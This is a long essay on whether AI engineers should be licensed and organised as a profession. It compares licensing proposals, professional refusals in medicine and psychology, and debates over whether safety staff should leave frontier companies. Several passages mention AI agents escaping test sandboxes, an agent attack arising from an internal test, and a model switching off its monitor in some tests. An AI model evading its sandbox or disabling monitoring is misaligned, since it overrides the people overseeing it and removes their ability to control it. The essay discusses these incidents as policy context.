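The ACM and employers both organised against licensing. The Rice professors credit the ACM with holding back the push for licensing, and its withdrawal may have delayed the exam, but by 2013 nobody was preventing software engineers from taking it. Resistance from employers did more damage to licensing, because it helped produce the industrial exemption and, in Alberta, helped change the law within weeks of a court case. AI companies would probably object, as Alberta's technology companies did, that a compulsory licence makes hiring harder. Parnas suspects that employers also resist licensing because employees are easier to manage if they think their only job is to please their employer.

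Employers don't always win. Golden notes that some states passed their first licensing laws only after engineering failures had killed people. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig blew out in 2010, killing 11 workers, federal regulators spent six years writing new safety rules. The rules require a licensed engineer to certify certain changes and repairs to the casing and cement that seal a well, even though the industry's engineers are usually exempt.

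## Should AI engineers need a licence?

Probably only a few AI engineers should need a licence. A licence for everyone who builds AI would cover a lot of harmless work and miss engineers abroad who build some of the most powerful models. A licence for the people who approve dangerous tests and releases would be easier to define and enforce. Supporters of licensing can point to one advantage it has over voluntary codes. A company can easily replace an engineer who refuses to do unsafe work, but not if every replacement would face a penalty for doing it.

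### Licensing people or licensing models

Politicians who talk about licensing AI usually mean licensing companies or models rather than engineers. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026 to oversee the most advanced and dangerous AI development, according to his announcement, carried by Targeted News Service. The bill would let the government block dangerous models. In September, he had also backed a law to put independent monitors inside AI companies, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026).

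A power to block a model isn't quite a licensing power, because the company doesn't need approval before it goes ahead. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the United States already licenses frontier models in practice, through a federal framework that is voluntary in name only. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have licensed the outside organisations that check AI companies, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026).

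Unlike a model licence, which applies to one product, a personal licence covers an engineer's work in every job, and a board can revoke it for misconduct on any project. A licence for releasing models wouldn't have covered the internal test that led to the Hugging Face attack. A personal licence could have covered the people who set up the test, although it isn't obvious that any of them broke a rule a board would have enforced.

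A country can license AI engineers and also regulate AI products and companies. Aviation regulators certify aircraft and also license pilots and mechanics. In the Law Gazette, the barrister Jacob Turner and the AI policy specialist Tristan Goodman make the same point about British finance, where regulators can punish both a firm and the people who work there.

### Sharma's scheme

Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham, has the most developed proposal for licensing AI engineers. *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (Sharma, 2025) argues that the main problem is engineers who either don't know how to build better systems or are ordered not to. She would make it illegal to build commercial AI products without a licence.

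Her main example is the COVID-19 pandemic. Developers produced hundreds of AI tools for diagnosing patients and predicting the spread of the virus, some within four weeks. Reviewers later found basic errors in how the developers had trained and tested the tools, and judged none ready for real patients, although hospitals were already using some.

Suppose an engineer is building a tool of this kind under Sharma's scheme. She has a degree from an accredited university and a licence from a board of AI engineers. A guideline written by independent experts requires her to test the tool on patients from hospitals that supplied none of the training data. Her manager wants to skip the test and sell the tool next week. She can cite the guideline and refuse, and if the company forces her to break it, the company risks being sued.

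If she gives in, a colleague or a member of the public can report her to the board, which can fine her, put her on probation, or suspend or revoke her licence. Injured patients can also sue her for malpractice. In an earlier essay, *Setting a Higher Bar*, Sharma (2023) expects employers to pay for engineers' malpractice insurance, as hospitals do for doctors. Engineers might also have to record their design decisions, much as doctors keep consultation notes. These records would help patients show where the mistake happened.

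The malpractice rule would protect careful engineers too. A jury couldn't assume negligence just because a patient had suffered harm. Other engineers would testify about whether the defendant had met the profession's standard of care. AI safety mostly lacks such a standard, but Sharma argues that professions start with crude rules against the worst practices and refine them later.

Sharma has partly changed her mind about how to start making AI engineering a profession. In 2023 she wrote that Congress or the states would first need to pass a licensing law. In her October 2026 interview with Gosier, she said that professionalising the field was "not a quick fix, like passing a law that AI engineers need licenses". She said engineers first need ways to meet freely, share information and build up skills, because "that's the way professions develop". She also admitted that she hadn't expected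 rogue AI so soon. When she wrote her article she was thinking about harms such as misinformation and racial bias, and her scheme fits those better than it fits agents that escape from a test.

### Three other proposals

The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) holds that anyone who designs, develops or oversees an AI system with a direct impact on public safety should meet the same licensing standards as other engineers. It also wants software upgrades to get as much care as the original launch, which would matter a lot for models that companies update every few weeks. NSPE represents licensed engineers, so more licensing would probably bring it more members.

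BCS, the British IT institute, wants everyone in a "high-stakes" AI role to be a registered professional. Its chief executive at the time, Rashik Parmar, told Futurescot that doctors can be struck off a register and asked why AI professionals shouldn't be licensed too. BCS was thinking of the Post Office scandal, in which British prosecutors used faulty computer evidence against people who ran local post offices. Because non-specialists made many of the worst decisions in that case, BCS also wants chief executives and boards to be accountable.

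NiFhaolain and colleagues, computer scientists at University College Dublin, would license far fewer people. Under their 2023 proposal, certain AI systems would need the signature of an "AI Architect", who would check the data and the system at set points during development and again at deployment. Other programmers would need no licence. The architect's legal duties would come before her duties to her employer, and firing her for carrying out the legal ones could count as wrongful dismissal.

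She would also need insurance to compensate people harmed by her mistakes. NiFhaolain and colleagues found that 69 of Ireland's 229 regulated professions must carry this insurance, and that all 69 could harm people's health, safety or rights. Governments would begin creating demand for architects by requiring one on every AI system they buy.

| Proposal | Who would need a licence or registration | Help for someone who refuses |
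|---|---|---|
| Sharma | Engineers who build commercial AI products | Binding standards to cite, and legal risk for the employer |
| NSPE | People whose AI systems directly affect public safety | None specified |
| BCS | Technologists in high-stakes AI roles | Whistleblowing routes |
| Dublin | People who sign off certain systems | Protection from dismissal |

### Why an engineer can't refuse alone

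Strümke, Slavkovik and Madai (2021), in *The social dilemma in artificial intelligence development*, explain why they think a licence has to be compulsory. An engineer who finds that a hiring tool discriminates against minorities can tell her managers, but they may ignore her and threaten to replace her. If she refuses to continue, she loses her job and society gains nothing, because somebody else finishes the tool.

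An example with invented numbers shows how a licence could change this. Suppose the engineer values keeping her job at 10 points and would lose 4 points, as a member of society, from the harm an unsafe system causes. If nobody will build the system, the company drops it and she keeps her job. With a licence, if she builds it, she has a 30% chance of losing a career worth 50 points, an expected loss of 15 points.

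| Her choice | If somebody else would build it | If nobody else would build it |
|---|---|---|
| Build it, with no licence to lose | 10 − 4 = 6 | 10 − 4 = 6 |
| Build it, with a licence to lose | 6 − 15 = −9 | 6 − 15 = −9 |
| Refuse | −4 | 10 |

Without a licence, refusing is better for the engineer only if she is more than 71% sure, on these numbers, that everyone else will refuse too, and she has little reason to be. With a licence, refusing is better in both columns. Any replacement also has a licence to lose and refuses for the same reason, so the company finds nobody and she gets 10 points, compared with the 6 she gets today by going along.

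Strümke and colleagues think this would also help companies, since none would have to worry about a rival whose engineers were willing to do the unethical work.

The result depends heavily on enforcement. The expected loss must be more than 10 points for the engineer to refuse even when she expects somebody else to agree, which means the board has to catch more than 20% of offenders. Missouri's board took four and a half years to revoke two licences after the fatal Hyatt Regency collapse. A board that had to act before anybody was hurt would probably catch fewer offenders. But even a 5% chance of being caught would help a little, because the engineer would then refuse if she was 54% sure that others would refuse too.

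The table also depends on everyone agreeing that the system is unsafe. If the dispute is about a model that switched off its monitor in four of 1,000 tests, a licensed replacement may honestly think the model is fine, and no board could fairly punish them for that judgement.

Strümke and colleagues take medicine as their model because they believe doctors can refuse unethical work without fear of the consequences. They concede that medicine's system isn't foolproof. In the early 1990s Stephen Bolsin, an anaesthetist in Bristol, warned that too many babies were dying after heart surgery at his hospital. His licence didn't protect him from his colleagues' hostility, and he eventually moved to Australia. In 1998 the medical regulator struck off one of the surgeons and the hospital's chief executive, but it could discipline the chief executive only because he was also a doctor. A regulator of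 AI engineers would likewise have no power over managers who didn't hold a licence.

### Who would need one, and what would they have to know?

Building a frontier model involves people who collect data, design training runs, maintain servers, write tests and build products. Some of them already belong to another profession. Turner and Goodman would define an AI professional as "an individual who develops AI systems in the course of business". Because this definition depends on what a person does, a company could not avoid the law by changing job titles. But it would also cover a programmer who builds a chatbot for a shoe shop, and might not cover an evaluator who only tests models.

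Supporters have two replies. Strümke and colleagues would limit the licence to medium- and high-risk systems, using the categories in the EU's AI law. Sharma would let the licensing board decide which work needs a licence and revise that over time, noting that nurse practitioners now hold licences for work that only doctors used to do. Both replies help with the shoe shop, but it would still be hard to decide which of the hundreds of people who contributed to a frontier model had to be licensed. The Dublin proposal avoids this problem by licensing only the person who signs.

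Deciding what an exam should cover is also difficult, as the software engineers who opposed the Texas licence argued. Sharma replies that some people build models today without the basic statistics they need, and that the field already has methods for finding bias and for red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). An exam on these subjects might well have kept some of the COVID tools out of hospitals. It would help much less with frontier models, because the people who ran OpenAI's hacking tests could almost certainly have passed it. Their mistake was to trust a sandbox that several capable models could escape. For engineers like them, a board's power to investigate afterwards would be more useful than an entrance exam.

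### What licensing has done in other occupations

Licences tend to raise pay and keep people out of an occupation. In *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (2023), the economists Morris Kleiner and Evan Soltas compared occupations that some states license and others don't, allowing for general differences between states and between occupations. They estimated that licensing an occupation raises wages by about 15% and hours per worker by 3%, and cuts employment by 29%. Overall, they estimated that licensing reduced the benefit workers and customers got from the occupation by about 12%. Peter Blair and Bobby Chung (2019) compared places on either side of state borders and found that licensing reduced the number of workers by 17% to 27%.

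These figures come from occupations that only some states license, which leaves out doctors and lawyers, so they aren't a forecast for AI. Some people who think AI is moving too fast might welcome a 29% fall in the number of AI engineers. But a licence that also covered safety researchers would reduce their numbers too.

The evidence that licensing improves quality is weaker. A White House review in 2015 found that stricter licensing was linked to better quality in only 2 of 12 studies. *Consumer Protection in an Online World*, by Chiara Farronato and colleagues, used data from a website where people hire builders and decorators. Customers gave far more weight to prices and reviews than to licences, and stricter state rules were linked to higher prices but not to happier customers.

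The best evidence for licensing comes from midwifery. American states began to license midwives at different times between 1900 and 1940, and Mark Anderson and colleagues (2020) used those differences to estimate that licensing cut maternal deaths by roughly 7%. Midwives may be a better comparison for AI engineers than decorators are, because their mistakes could kill and customers couldn't easily judge the work beforehand. However, the authorities already knew that hygiene saved lives and could require midwives to learn it. AI safety has few practices that anyone could recommend with the same confidence.

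Supporters of licensing can fairly object that most of these studies don't measure the benefit they care about. Kleiner and Soltas estimated the value of licensing from the behaviour of workers and customers, but Sharma is concerned about people who are neither, such as someone arrested because a facial recognition system misidentified him. Preventing one major disaster could outweigh many years of higher wages, but no study of ordinary occupations can show whether a licence would prevent one.

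### Who would run the board?

Sharma wants AI engineers to run the licensing board because they understand the technology. But most people who have trained a frontier model work for a handful of companies, and many own shares in them. They could write weak rules that suit their employers, or rules so expensive to follow that no new company could compete. Strümke and colleagues fear that large companies would "support" the organisations that write ethics codes in return for influence over their content.

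Similarly, North Carolina's dental board, dominated by practising dentists, told people who weren't dentists to stop selling cheap teeth whitening. The Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that a board dominated by the profession it regulates can be sued under competition law unless the state actively supervises it.

Sharma (2025) recognises professional protectionism as a risk, but she argued in a 2023 essay that requiring companies to hold licences would protect big companies even more. A company licence stays with the company when an engineer leaves, whereas she keeps a personal licence and can show it to investors if she starts a rival firm. She would still need enough computing power to train a frontier model, which few start-ups can afford. Lawmakers could reduce conflicts of interest on the licensing board by filling most of its seats with people from outside the industry and barring all members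 from owning shares in AI companies. The board would then depend on its minority of engineers for technical advice.

### Engineers abroad and open-weight models

In the payoff table, a licence works because every engineer who could replace one who refuses is also licensed. But an American licence wouldn't bind an engineer in Beijing or London, so a company with offices abroad could move the work there. A foreign competitor could also build what the American engineers refused to. Sharma told Gosier that China is producing models of comparable power and that American companies are unlikely to slow down unless their rivals do.

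Supporters can reply that a government can regulate what is sold in its territory, wherever it was made. The EU already does this with medicines. A Qualified Person in the EU generally has to certify each imported batch. A country could ban the sale of a high-risk AI system until a licensed person had approved it. The Dublin idea of starting with government purchases would be the easiest version to enforce. Turner and Goodman also think that high professional standards could attract customers, as they have for British lawyers and accountants.

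Licensing doesn't work well for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify for free. A licence could stop an American company's staff from publishing dangerous weights. But if a foreign company published them, an American hobbyist could remove the safeguards, and under a definition like Turner and Goodman's he wouldn't need a licence because nobody was paying him. Supporters could still say that hobbyists can't train frontier models, so licensing professionals covers the most expensive and dangerous step, but that is true only in countries that require a licence.

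### What does a licence mean when AI writes the code?

At the leading companies, AI now writes most of the code. An engineer who refuses a task might therefore find that her replacement is a model, which has no career to lose. One person can also supervise far more work than she can check. Suppose a team of agents writes 100,000 lines of code in a day and a careful reviewer reads 400 lines an hour. Reading it all would take 250 hours, or about 42 people reading for six hours each. (These numbers are invented too, but a reviewer who went much faster would miss a lot.)

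In older branches of engineering, a licensed engineer may generally seal drawings by unlicensed staff only if she supervised and controlled the work. If the same rule applied to AI, a model's work would be treated much like an unlicensed junior's, and whoever assigned the task would be responsible for the result. The rule would also close the loophole in the payoff table, because a company that replaced the engineer with a model would still need a licensed person to take responsibility for the work.

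A licensed engineer risks becoming a scapegoat. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. If an engineer signs for 100,000 lines of code that she can't read, her signature protects the company, but the public learns almost nothing from it.

A licence would make more sense if it covered decisions instead of code, because one person can't read everything that AI agents write. She can still decide whether a test may start, what the model can reach on the internet, who watches it and when to stop. These decisions are few enough for a named person to make carefully, and a board could judge them afterwards from written records.

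Such a law could be limited to companies above the $500 million revenue threshold in California's SB 53. Each company would need a licensed person to approve every dangerous test and every release of a frontier model. If that person refused, the company could ask another licence holder, who would have to sign in their own name after seeing the first person's written objection.

There might be only a few hundred such people in the United States, most of them working for about half a dozen companies, so the board would struggle to find members who had never worked with the person they were judging. The board would also need standards before it could discipline anybody, and to write them, engineers at rival companies would have to compare what had gone wrong in their own tests. That is a good reason to follow Sharma's newer advice and build the association before the licence.

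## Can a profession refuse a kind of work altogether?

A profession can forbid its members to do a kind of work, but the work usually goes on anyway. The American Medical Association has told doctors to stay out of executions since 1980, but prisons have still found people to help, including doctors who ignore the rule. A refusal has more effect when the employer can't easily replace the people who refuse and the law doesn't override it. AI safety staff are in a weak position on both counts, and they disagree about whether to refuse.

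### Reporting a defect and opposing a project

Most of the duties covered so far deal with defects. If an engineer finds that a bridge's beams are too thin, she reports it and the builder fits thicker ones. She and her employer both want the bridge built. If she thinks nobody should build it at all, a duty to report defects doesn't help her, because the bridge may not have any.

Professional codes mostly deal with defects in the work. The NSPE code, for instance, forbids engineers to seal plans that break engineering standards, but it has no list of things they must never build. Colleagues can agree more easily about a defect than about whether a weapon should exist, because that question depends on politics and on guesses about the future.

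An AI evaluator who finds that a model can escape its sandbox has found a defect, which the company can fix by building a better sandbox. But no sandbox would resolve the objection of a colleague who thinks companies shouldn't be training models this capable, because that objection is to the work itself.

### Doctors and executions

The American Medical Association (AMA) takes no position on the death penalty. Its 1980 policy only calls for keeping doctors out of the process, according to American Medical News (2004). The current rule, in the AMA's *Capital punishment*, leaves each doctor's opinion of executions to her conscience but forbids her to take part in one, because she belongs to "a profession dedicated to preserving life".

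The rule specifies what counts as taking part in an execution. A doctor may not prescribe or prepare the drugs, insert the intravenous line, monitor the prisoner's vital signs, test the equipment or give technical advice. She may relieve a prisoner's suffering while he awaits execution, and she may certify his death once someone else has declared it.

Only state medical boards can take away a doctor's licence. But Alper (2009), in *The Role of State Medical Boards in Regulating Physician Participation in Executions*, found that few, if any, had seriously investigated a complaint about a doctor who took part in an execution.

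North Carolina's medical board tried to enforce the rule. In January 2007 it announced that doctors could attend executions, but that it might discipline them for "any verbal or physical activity" that helped carry one out. A 1909 state law required a doctor to be present. The corrections department sued in March, saying that the threat had made it impossible to find doctors, and a trial judge ruled in its favour, according to American Medical News (2007). The state's Supreme Court also ruled for the department in 2009, American Medical News (2009) reports. The dissenting judges thought that the board had acted within its powers and that only the legislature should change them, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *North Carolina Supreme Court Overrules State Medical Board's Ban on Doctor Participation*.

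The legislature later did so. Its statute provides that any assistance with an execution "does not constitute the practice of medicine or surgery", which leaves the board very little to regulate. In 2015 lawmakers also allowed nurses and paramedics to do the monitoring. Even so, North Carolina carried out no executions for nearly two decades after August 2006. Lawsuits over its execution procedures were the main reason, but the shortage of willing doctors added to the state's difficulties.

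In 2006 a federal judge ordered Missouri to use an anaesthesiologist in executions. The state wrote to 298 of them and all refused, so the state appealed and got the order overturned. In California that February, two anaesthesiologists withdrew hours before an execution when they learned they might have to step in if the prisoner woke up. The AMA had already protested, in a statement carried by DOTmed, that the judge in that case, Jeremy Fogel, was disregarding doctors' ethical obligations. California called off the execution and has not executed anyone since.

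Most states that wanted to carry out executions got around doctors' refusal to take part. They used paramedics, nurses and trained prison staff, and kept the names of helpers secret. The United States executed more than 40 people in 2025. Drugs were harder to replace than doctors. When manufacturers began refusing to supply them in about 2011, states postponed executions, bought from small pharmacies whose names they hid, and eventually turned to nitrogen gas and firing squads.

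*Lethal Injection and Physicians* reports that some doctors who take part in executions say they prevent needless pain. They argue that the prisoner will die anyway and that an unskilled person may botch the execution. Safety staff make a similar argument for staying at AI companies. The AMA answers that a doctor who makes executions run smoothly is still helping to kill people, and that the public needs to know doctors won't do that.

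### Psychologists and interrogation

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the American military and the CIA wanted psychologists to help with interrogations. Two psychologists, James Mitchell and Bruce Jessen, designed a CIA programme that included waterboarding, and the agency paid their company $81 million. Others advised interrogators at Guantánamo Bay.

The American Psychological Association (APA) made it easier for psychologists to assist with national-security interrogations. In 2002 it revised its ethics code to let members obey the law or a legal authority if either conflicted with the code and they couldn't resolve the conflict. In 2005 an APA task force decided that psychologists could ethically assist with such interrogations. Six of the task force's nine voting members had ties to the military or intelligence agencies.

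A journalist's account of contacts between the APA and the government led the association to hire David Hoffman, a former federal prosecutor, to investigate. In his July 2015 report, Hoffman found that APA officials, chiefly the ethics director, Stephen Behnke, had colluded with Defense Department officials to keep the association's guidelines loose enough not to restrict the department more than its own rules did. He concluded that their main motive was to please the department, which employs many psychologists. He also found that the APA had mishandled ethics complaints to protect psychologists who worked in national security. He did not find that anyone had written the 2002 revision to help interrogators. Behnke and several others dispute the report and sued for defamation.

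In August 2015 the APA's council voted 157 to 1 to bar psychologists from national-security interrogations. By the end of the year the Pentagon had sharply cut back what psychologists did with detainees at Guantánamo. This is a rare case of a powerful employer obeying a professional ban, but the Pentagon gave up little by complying. The CIA's interrogation programme had been over for years, and a 2009 executive order already forbade its methods.

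The doctors' refusal came at the right time. In 2006 the American Medical Association (AMA) and the American Psychiatric Association both barred their members from taking direct part in interrogations, and the *AMA code of medical ethics chapter 9* (2016) still has a separate rule on the subject. The Pentagon responded that it would try to use psychologists instead, so the refusal sent the work to a neighbouring profession whose leaders wanted it.

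An association for AI safety staff could fail as the APA did, without anyone taking a bribe, if its leaders just wanted to stay on good terms with the companies that employ its members.

### Google and Project Maven

AI workers have no body like the AMA, so they have refused work as employees. In April 2018 about 4,000 Google employees asked their chief executive to end the company's part in Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. They also wanted a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build "warfare technology" (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software*, 2018). About a dozen people resigned, and Google decided not to renew the contract (Castelino, *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons*, 2018). In June it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

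The employees wrote that Microsoft and Amazon's participation "doesn't make this any less risky for Google" (quoted by Common Dreams, 2018). That is a fair point about the risk to Google, but the protest mostly didn't change what the Pentagon could do. Other contractors carried on, and in 2024 the data company Palantir won a Maven contract worth up to $480 million.

Google had written the ban on weapons itself, so it could also drop it, and it did so in February 2025, arguing that democracies should lead in AI. In spring 2026 it agreed to let the military use its Gemini models on classified networks. About 1,000 employees signed a letter against the deal, according to PixelMind AI's *1,000 Google Workers Sign Letter Against Pentagon AI Deal*, a summary of reporting by Fortune. This time management did not back down, and Nolan's *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*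 (2026) describes the employees' leverage as limited. Google's parent had roughly 190,000 employees by late 2025, so about 0.5% of them signed, compared with about 5% of roughly 85,000 in early 2018.

Employees had also seen protesters lose their jobs. In April 2024 Google fired about 50 people after sit-ins over a cloud contract with the Israeli government. Microsoft fired several employees over similar protests in 2025. But in September of that year it cut off some services to an Israeli military unit, after The Guardian reported that the unit was storing Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. The staff campaign may have contributed to that decision, though the newspaper story was the immediate cause.

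### When does refusal work?

Whether a refusal works seems to depend mostly on whether the employer can find substitutes. Unity within a profession helps only if the substitutes belong to it. The 298 anaesthesiologists in Missouri were fully united, and the state went ahead without them. AI companies can hire from physics and mathematics as well as computer science, and their own models do a growing share of the research. They would struggle to replace a few hundred of their best people quickly, but a refusal by a few dozen safety researchers probably wouldn't delay a model for long.

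The law can also decide whether people may refuse a kind of work. North Carolina's courts and legislature overrode the medical board, but Congress lets prison employees refuse to take part in federal executions on moral or religious grounds. AI staff have no protection as clear as that. American labour law protects employees who act together over pay and conditions, but it protects them much less when they protest about what the company sells. New York's section 740 would protect someone who refused to join in a dangerous activity, provided she could point to a specific danger.

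### Should safety staff leave?

In October 2026 Yoshua Bengio published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), an open letter to the researchers he had trained and those who had trained on his work. He argues that safety teams aren't slowing a dangerous race enough, partly because their work sometimes conflicts with the company's main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He rejects the claim that America must get to self-improving AI before China does, and each company's claim that only it would use the technology morally. He doesn't condemn those who stay, and he grants that they have far more information and resources than outsiders. He is also hiring for LawZero, the nonprofit he founded to build safer AI, which had just received promises of more than $200 million from Canada and Germany.

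Others go further and object to the safety work itself. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, argues that most safety work at the companies "enables or excuses continued scaling". Douglas (2026), in *The Siren Song of the Inside Game*, argues that company jobs affect the rest of the field, because young researchers who hope to work at a frontier company become careful about criticising it.

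The blogger Scott Alexander has made the best-known case for staying. He wants a pause that governments and companies all join or, failing that, one among the most careful companies, as he repeats in a reply quoted by Pace (2026) in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*. But he expects that a general pause probably won't happen. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, sets out the rest of the argument. If the race continues, a lot depends on careful companies being in front and making their models safe, and quitting makes both less likely. If 50 of a company's 1,000 researchers leave because they fear a catastrophe, the company can replace them as researchers, but it may have lost most of the people who would have argued for delaying a dangerous release.

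Some evidence suggests that safety staff inside AI companies make a difference. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal safety tests, which people had to run and take seriously.

The argument depends on the careful company having a lead and being willing to use it for safety. A pseudonymous critic, CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, expects Anthropic's lead to be less than a month, which leaves little time to solve a problem nobody has solved yet. Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, objects that every side in a race believes "we are the good guys, so we must get there first", and that the plan is in practice much the same as an openly nationalist one. Mowshowitz thinks that people who resign publicly have clearly raised awareness, and that a reasonable number of resignations might even help the fallback.

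Refusing harmful work can reduce harm even if somebody else does it instead. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a guide from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, points out that a company offers a job to the person it expects to do it best, so if the work is harmful, that person will probably do more harm than the runner-up. The guide suggests avoiding jobs whose main effect is to speed up the most powerful AI, but it considers some safety jobs among the most useful anywhere.

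That distinction between jobs seems about right. Someone who monitors unreleased agents can hardly do it from outside the company, and the agents will run whether or not she is there. Someone who makes the next model more capable will find it much harder to explain how staying helps. Safety staff can also take a middle course by leaving to do safety work elsewhere. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026 to join METR, and explains in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety. Six METR staff have since received access to Anthropic much like an employee's, so leaving a company no longer has to mean losing access to its models.

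### What could a divided profession agree on?

AI researchers are far from agreeing that frontier development is too dangerous to the public for anyone to do. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers in which just over half put the chance of human extinction, or something about as bad, at 10% or more. A professional body would lose most of its members at the frontier companies if it declared this work unethical, and would lose people who agree with Bengio if it declared the work acceptable.

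An association could copy the AMA and take no position on the project while listing acts that its members may not perform. One candidate is helping to build weapons that choose their own targets, which IASEAI has already considered. Another might be deliberately training a model to deceive its evaluators outside a controlled experiment. People who disagree about much else could probably sign such a list, although it would not restrict most frontier work.

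A professional body could also defend members who refuse a kind of work without requiring all members to refuse it. The AMA holds that a doctor should not have to help establish whether a prisoner is mentally fit for execution if doing so violates her beliefs, and that she should be free to hand the case to a colleague. An AI company could let researchers leave a project on the same terms, with no loss of pay or shares. This wouldn't stop the project, but managers would learn how many of their staff thought it was wrong.

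A conditional promise could go further. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) proposes that a company stop its capability research, move the staff to safety and product work, and resume if no rival follows. Irving admits that this is hard to run, because the company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether rivals were responding. A professional body could offer individuals a simpler version. Researchers would confidentially sign a promise to stop capability research, which would take effect only once, say, two thirds of the capability researchers at each leading company had signed. Nobody would have to refuse alone, and a count of signatures is much less ambiguous than a rival's intentions. The body would need a way to check who had signed without letting employers find out. It would also have to persuade researchers in China to sign, or explain to American researchers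 why they should stop even if those in China don't.
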